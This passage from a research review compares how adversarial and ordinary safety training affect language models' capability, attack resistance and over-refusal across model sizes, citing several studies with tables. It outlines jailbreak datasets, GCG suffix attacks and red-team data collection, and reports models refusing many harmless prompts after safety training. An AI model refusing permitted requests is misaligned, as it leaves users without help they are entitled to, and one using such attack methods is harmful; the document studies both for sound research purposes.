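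The final dataset has 800 examples of the first kind and 200 of the second. Zhu and colleagues also varied the proportions while keeping the total at 1,000. A larger share of harmful examples made attacks less successful, and a larger share of harmless ones reduced over-refusal. With a fixed amount of data, changing the mixture therefore trades one benefit for the other, as changing the weight does in TRADES.

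### Costs in newer models

AdvChain had little effect on capability. DeepSeek-R1-7B gained 0.6 points on the mathematics test MATH-500, but lost 2.0 on the harder AIME 2024 and 1.1 on a programming test. AIME has only 30 problems, so a 2-point loss amounts to less than one problem. Qwen3-4B, another reasoning model, lost between 0.6 and 1.9 points on the same tests. A teacher model writes AdvChain's adversarial data in advance, whereas R2D2 and CAT generate new attacks against the model as it learns.

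Ordinary safety data can cost far more. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. No attacker had altered the questions. In one dataset, SafeChain, the answers include long reasoning. In the other, DirectRefusal, they consist of a short fixed thought and a refusal:

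| Version of the 32B model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning accuracy is the average score on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9 points, leaving it below its level before the model learned to reason. This is probably because the model learned to reason only briefly about everything, as every example in its safety training did. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points but left many more harmful answers than DirectRefusal.

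Results vary among models of the same size. After training on SafeChain, a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1.0 point on GPQA. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model generated the SafeChain answers, so they resembled the 32B model's own. LIMO, another 32B model, lost 8.1 points, yet its share of harmful answers didn't fall (29.5% before safety training and 30.5% after).

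Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, also used only ordinary safety data, but tested the results with attacks. They built on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request, making the safe answer relatively more likely. They sorted the pairs by difficulty and trained the model in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. A pair is easy if the model's own answer before this training is already closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one.

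Over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and five kinds of attack, the average success rate was 37.4% with standard DPO and 20.9% with the new order. These are the costs, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | MMLU, standard DPO | MMLU, easy to hard | XSTest refusals, standard DPO | XSTest refusals, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 59.9% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0% | 70.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
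| Yi-1.5-9B | 62.9% | 59.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

MMLU scores were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard DPO, a gap larger than the variation between runs. This doesn't include any drop caused by standard DPO itself. Over-refusal hardly changed, but the models refused almost none of the XSTest prompts, so a harder test might show a difference.

### How much the attacks add

If safety training without any attacks can lower reasoning accuracy by 30 points, a loss after adversarial safety training may have little to do with the attacks. The clean test is to train the same model twice on the same safety data, with and without attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with CAPO on two models. The table shows changes in percentage points from the original model:

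| Model | MMLU, without attacks | MMLU, with attacks | GCG success, without attacks | GCG success, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −0.1 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −52.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −4.1 | −2.2 | +2.5 | −25.0 |

Only the training with attacks made the models more robust. Gemma's small loss on MMLU came almost entirely from the attacks. Phi-3-Mini lost more when trained without attacks, so its loss came from the additional training itself. Each kind of training was run only once, and each MMLU score has a standard error of about 0.6 points from chance, so the difference of 1.3 points for Gemma could be noise. MMLU also doesn't measure refusals in chat, which were most of the damage from R2D2.

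## Do larger language models pay less for adversarial safety training?

Gemma 2B and Phi-3-Mini come from different companies, so we can't tell from their losses whether a larger model would lose less than a smaller one. Testing this means giving models of several sizes the same training. Researchers have done this with ordinary safety training and with text classifiers under attack. For chat models trained on attacks, the most direct comparison covers only two sizes.

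### The alignment tax

The idea that larger models pay less goes back to Anthropic, where Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. (This is a different Bai from the first author of *MixedNUTS*.) Their method has three steps:

1. Paid workers talk to a model that offers two answers at each turn. In some conversations they ask for help and pick the more helpful answer. In others they try to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful one.
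2. A second model, the preference model, learns from these choices to score answers.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher scores.

They then compared each assistant with the raw language model it started from, using MMLU and other tests of knowledge and common sense. Without worked examples in the prompt, training lowered the small models' average scores and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With worked examples, the two large models scored about the same as before training. Models that had first trained on Python code showed the same pattern on programming tests. Bai and colleagues called the loss an "alignment tax" and the gain an "alignment bonus", and warned that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

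People wrote the attacks used in this training, whereas in strict adversarial training a program searches for new ones against the model as it learns. The training also taught helpfulness and harmlessness together. Learning to follow instructions can raise test scores, so a large model's scores could rise overall even if the harmlessness training lowered them. To separate the two effects, one would have to train a model of each size on helpfulness alone and compare its scores with those of the model trained on both.

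Bai and colleagues give two other reasons for caution. They collected the human choices mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better. They also listed the possible answers in the multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Still, their explanation for the pattern is plausible. They cite earlier evidence that larger models learn more effectively from additional training and forget much less of what they had already learned.

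An earlier paper from the same company suggests that the result depends on the test. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used a long prompt instead of reinforcement learning to make models helpful, honest and harmless. In one set of tests, the prompt made small models clearly worse and the two largest clearly better. On Lambada, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, it caused a small drop in performance that didn't change noticeably with model size.

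### A dial between helpful and harmless

The preference models offer a cleaner test of size. Bai and colleagues trained them with a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmless}}$$

The weight λ works much like the one in TRADES. A higher λ puts more emphasis on recognising harmful answers, which makes the model somewhat worse at judging helpful ones. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion.

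The large model is 4,000 times the size of the small one, and its loss is a fifth as large. If the decline were steady, each tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about a third. The data and the range of weights were the same at both sizes, so this is good evidence that the trade-off shrinks as models grow.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues kept the number of training comparisons at 42,000 and varied the share that concerned harmlessness rather than helpfulness from none to all. Preference models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. For example, a model trained only on harmlessness data may prefer an evasive answer to a useful one. Training on both kinds removed most of the problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact mixture. Bai and colleagues think this may be because larger models are better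 at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

But a preference model only grades answers. An assistant trained with it can still refuse too much, and one of their early assistants probably did. It scored extremely well on harmlessness but less well on helpfulness, since a reply like "I can't answer that" avoids harm and is easy to learn. They partly corrected this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

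### The same jailbreaks at two sizes

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured over-refusal directly in two of Meta's chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose the attacks for each model separately:

1. Take 5,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests disguised with role play, invented scenarios and similar tricks. Let the model answer each one 64 times, and have three judge models vote on whether each answer is harmful.
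2. Keep the requests that succeeded at least once but not every time. This left 2,388 for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model.
3. Rank these by how often they succeeded, and train the model on the hardest half. The target for each request is one of the model's own safe answers.

The attacks therefore work against the particular model, but they stay fixed during training, unlike those of R2D2 and CAT. Gupta and colleagues also trained on a random half of the requests instead of the hardest half. In the mixed versions, they alternated the attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as an elaborate role play that leads up to an innocent question.

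The table gives the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks and the share of harmless prompts that each model refused. Two test sets contain jailbreak-shaped prompts and one contains plain ones:

| Model and training | Attack success | Jailbreak-shaped prompts refused, first and second set | Plain prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
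| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| 8B, hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |
| 3B, before | 20.1% | 14.3%, 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0%, 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 91.4%, 92.3% | 43.5% |
| 3B, hardest half, mixed | 3.4% | 66.2%, 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half, mixed | 6.8% | 52.4%, 54.5% | 13.7% |

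Training on attacks alone made both models refuse most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The refusal rate on these prompts rose by 54 to 61 percentage points for the 8B model and by 70 to 77 points for the 3B model. On plain prompts, it rose by 28 to 31 points for the 8B model and by 38 to 50 points for the 3B model.

Training on the attacks caused nearly all of this increase in refusals. When Gupta and colleagues instead trained the models on the same number of plain harmless prompts, refusals of jailbreak-shaped prompts rose by at most 10 points, and refusals of plain prompts hardly changed.

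The mixed data helped both models, but the 3B model still refused more than half of the jailbreak-shaped prompts. On plain prompts, the two models had similar results. With the random half, the smaller model had the smaller increase, 8.6 points compared with 12.2 for the larger model. Gupta and colleagues conclude that capacity matters for telling a disguised harmful request from a harmless one that looks like it.

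### How much of the difference is size?

Every version of the 3B model ended with a lower attack success rate than the corresponding 8B version. Some of the 3B model's additional refusals may therefore be a side effect of its stronger protection.

Two of the mixed versions allow a closer comparison. Attacks succeed 5.1% of the time against the 8B model trained on the hardest half and 6.8% of the time against the 3B model trained on a random half. The 8B model refuses 49.0% and 51.2% of the jailbreak-shaped prompts, and the 3B model refuses 52.4% and 54.5%. The larger model is still better on both measures, but its refusal rate is only about 3 points lower, compared with 15 to 22 points lower when both models had identical training.

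The choice of data can also matter more than model size. The 3B model trained on the hardest half with mixing has nearly the same attack success rate as the 8B model trained on the random half without mixing (3.4% and 3.1%). The 3B model refuses fewer harmless prompts of every kind, with a large difference on plain ones (19.0% compared with 35.7%).

The two models also come from different releases, so their earlier training differed. Gupta and colleagues used the same learning rate for both and fine-tuned each with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. These settings may suit one size better than the other. The researchers list only one random seed, and they didn't test mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so the results cover over-refusal but not loss of capability.

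Even a perfect comparison of two model sizes couldn't show the shape of the trend. The loss of accuracy from adversarial training might keep shrinking beyond 8 billion parameters, level off, or grow again.

### Classifiers from 8 million to 12 billion parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered a far wider range of model sizes. They turned language models into classifiers that choose between two answers, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. They adversarially trained ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and versions of Qwen2.5, a newer family from Alibaba, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

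This was adversarial training in the strict sense. In each round, GCG or a simpler attack produced 200 new examples against the current model by adding a few meaningless words to the text. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, at most 800 attacked and the rest clean. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% at every size.

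Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Pythia models of every size trained with GCG matched or exceeded their initial accuracy. By this measure, there was no loss of accuracy for larger models to reduce, since even a model with fewer than 8 million parameters had none.

The form of the attack probably explains much of this. An attack on an image changes every pixel and can erase the weak features that a network with standard training uses. Here the attacker only adds words at the end, so the original email stays intact and the model can learn to ignore the addition. The clean examples in every round of training also helped the models keep their accuracy.

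Some of the tasks were easy as well. These are the lowest clean accuracies across random seeds before adversarial training:

| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or not | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Positive or negative film review | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Which of two answers is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |

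The smallest model already classifies 98% of emails correctly, so extra capacity can add little. The task in the last row, built from Bai and colleagues' human choices, is a better test because it is harder, but even the largest models got more than a quarter of its examples wrong.

Accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of error. Suppose a spam filter makes ten mistakes on 500 emails, flagging five harmless emails as spam and letting five spam emails through. If adversarial training makes it flag ten harmless emails and let no spam through, its accuracy stays at 98%, but it flags twice as many harmless emails. The equivalent for a chat model would be refusing twice as many harmless requests. Howe and colleagues used clean accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally.

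They also had no control group that continued training on clean examples alone. If that training would have raised accuracy by a point, an unchanged score after adversarial training would hide a one-point loss. With 500 test examples, a loss of half a point is only two or three messages.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each round took more. They were also more robust when the attacker put the meaningless words slightly before the end of the text, though no size of model reliably withstood an attack placed at the beginning. A larger classifier therefore gains more robustness from the same number of attacked examples, but this doesn't show that it loses less accuracy.

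Howe and colleagues also tested finished Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests. Before any attack, the 0.5-billion-parameter model refused 55.6% of them and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1%. The team didn't train these models adversarially, and the test contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

### Comparing finished models

Another approach is to test whether larger models refuse less, using models that developers have already released. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, with survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Their "safety tax" is the refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions, about topics such as gender equality and domestic violence, minus the refusal rate on 47 harmless ones.

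Across the instruction-tuned models, the rates were 23.9% and 12.4%, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. Among 17 models of known size, up to 32 billion parameters, the rank correlation between size and safety tax was 0.169 (p = 0.517). Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the safety tax depends on the training recipe rather than size.

Seventeen models are too few to establish the second half of that claim. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the data are consistent with the tax either falling moderately or rising substantially as models grow. The test also doesn't involve jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how well each model resists attacks.

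Neuwinger and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, translated them into 59 languages and made harmless versions with nearly the same wording. These are their results for some of the models:

| Model | Parameters | Success of translated attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.4% | 3.5% |
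| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 5.3% | 7.7% |

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B resist the attacks equally well, but the first refuses nine times as many harmless prompts. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B does worse than Qwen3.5-27B on both measures. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't remove the trade-off, and these figures support them. (Human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked, so the true over-refusal rates may be lower.)

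Scale may still have an effect. These models also differ in age, training data and safety training, and any of those differences could hide a benefit of size. Developers also choose how cautious a model should be. If a company adjusts all its models until they refuse about 5% of harmless prompts, their refusal rates on those prompts will be about the same even if the small models had to give up more robustness to reach that rate.

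*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a pattern that could arise in this way. Across several generations and sizes, refusal behaviour varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them. The paper's explanation is that safety training has more influence than scale. But it compares only a few generations, and the difference in over-refusal between families isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

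### Models of one size can pay very different prices

Neuwinger and colleagues' own training runs show how much a model's history matters. They trained four finished chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same safety data:

| Model | Attack success, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3%, 3.0% | 10.3%, 13.4% | 61.6%, 60.1% |
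| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3%, 3.0% | 23.2%, 13.5% | 70.2%, 63.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5%, 4.3% | 2.7%, 28.4% | 67.1%, 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9%, 1.7% | 4.5%, 14.1% | 72.0%, 65.2% |

Although the models are nearly equal in size, the change in over-refusal ranges from a fall of 9.7 points to a rise of 25.7. Much of this variation comes from how often the models refused harmless prompts before the training. Three of them end up refusing 13% to 14% of these prompts, but one started at 4.5% and another at 23.2%. The loss on MMLU also varies, from 1.5 to 7.1 points.

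Differences this large at one size would hide a size effect of a few points in a comparison of finished models from many developers. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that a second stage of training, on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers, lowered over-refusal in all four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 14.1% to 5.3%, close to its original rate.

Results for reasoning models also depend heavily on the method. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. One method, SafeChain, lowered refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection. Another, R2D, protected well but often made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

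### Comparisons within a family

Comparing sizes from one developer removes some of these differences. Zahraei and colleagues compared the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3, which went through the same stages of training. At the end, the safety tax was 9.8 points for the 7B and 25.3 for the 32B, the opposite of what the alignment-tax idea predicts.

The increase in refusals came from the later stages. The 32B model refused 20.5% of the sensitive questions before this training, 9.3% after the first stage, 18.6% after the second and 35.7% after the third. Its accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed between the last two stages. The larger model may have learned the intended caution more thoroughly, and if so, it might also be harder to attack. In Google's Gemma-3, refusals did not steadily rise or fall with model size. The 12B version refused 0.7% of the sensitive questions and the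 27B version 5.2%, with the 4B version in between.

Apertus, an open Swiss model, has 8B and 70B versions from the same release. The 8B model refused 10.2% of Neuwinger and colleagues' harmless prompts, and the 70B model refused 5.3%. On a second set of prompts, the figures were 12.2% and 7.5%. These lower refusal rates suggest a benefit of size, but the attack results were mixed. Translated attacks succeeded slightly more often against the 70B model than the 8B model (13.0% compared with 10.1%), while attacks adapted to local cultures succeeded less often (6.0% compared with 12.2%).

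The larger Apertus model lost its advantage when the researchers wrapped the prompts in jailbreaks. Attacks then succeeded about 31% of the time against both models, and the 8B model refused 5.3% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6.0% for the 70B. Results changed far more with a new version of the 8B model, whose over-refusal rate on the ordinary prompts rose to 25.1% while the success rate of translated attacks fell to 1.9%.

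### The same safety data at different sizes

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison, using the same training settings for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and models with 70 to 72 billion. It tests two kinds of answer to harmful requests in the training data. One contains a refusal statement, such as an apology for not being able to help, and the other only explains why the request is a problem. At every size, training with the refusal statement caused more false refusals, while training on the explanation alone caused the fewest and gave comparable protection.

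The wording of the training answers therefore still matters in a model with 70 billion parameters. The harm might still be smaller in large models, since an effect can have the same direction at every size but differ in strength.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applied safety training to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. After training, the two larger models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest resisted more than 75%, but all three refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

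According to the paper, teaching a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others it processes similarly. If a larger model processes a harmful request and its harmless lookalike less similarly, teaching it to refuse the harmful one should have less effect on its response to the harmless one. This would fit the results for the two Llama models, but those experiments didn't measure how similarly the models processed such prompts.

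None of this uses attacks generated during training, so it can't show what the attacks themselves would add at each size.

### Costs that refusal rates miss

Safety training can worsen a model's answers to harmless requests even when the model doesn't refuse them. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this effect by comparing safety-trained models with altered copies that cannot produce the activation pattern associated with refusal.

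Another language model then judged which of the two answers to each prompt was more helpful. The prompts sounded sensitive but were harmless. On the hardest prompts, refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness. On two other sets, much of the loss came from answers that were less practical or less complete. A larger model that refuses less could therefore still lose helpfulness in ways that refusal rates don't measure.

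This is close to a matched gap for chat models, because the two copies have the same size, architecture and original training. Yoon and colleagues tested only the strongest model from each of four families, all between 27 and 72 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the trade-off changes with size. Repeating the comparison on every size of one family would show this.

Commercial models are even harder to compare by size, because many developers don't disclose it. Zahraei and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 out of their correlation for this reason. GPT-5 had almost no safety tax and the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions, but it is newer than most of the other models. A company's more expensive model might likewise refuse less often because of its size, its training or a deliberate choice about caution.

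The table puts the comparisons side by side. "Developers' own" means that the researchers tested finished models and didn't control the safety training:

| Study | Sizes | Adversarial training? | Same recipe? | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, ordinary tests | Up to 52B | No, people wrote the attacks | Yes | Small models lose, 13B and 52B gain or hold steady |
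| Bai and colleagues, preference models | 13M to 52B | No | Yes | Smaller loss of helpfulness |
| Gupta and colleagues | 3B and 8B | Partly, with attacks fixed in advance | Yes, but different starting models | Fewer refusals of jailbreak-shaped prompts |
| Howe and colleagues | 7.6M to 11.6B | Yes, for classifiers | Yes, but fewer rounds for large models | Usually no loss of accuracy at any size |
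| Zahraei and colleagues, 17 models | Up to 32B | Developers' own | No | No clear relation |
| Zahraei and colleagues, OLMo-3 | 7B and 32B | Developers' own | Yes | More refusals |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, finished models | 8B to 70B | Developers' own | No | No clear relation |
| *Refuse without Refusal* | 2B to 72B | No | Yes | Refusal statements still cause false refusals |
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood* | 1.5B to 8B | No | Yes | More protection, but still over 20% false refusals |
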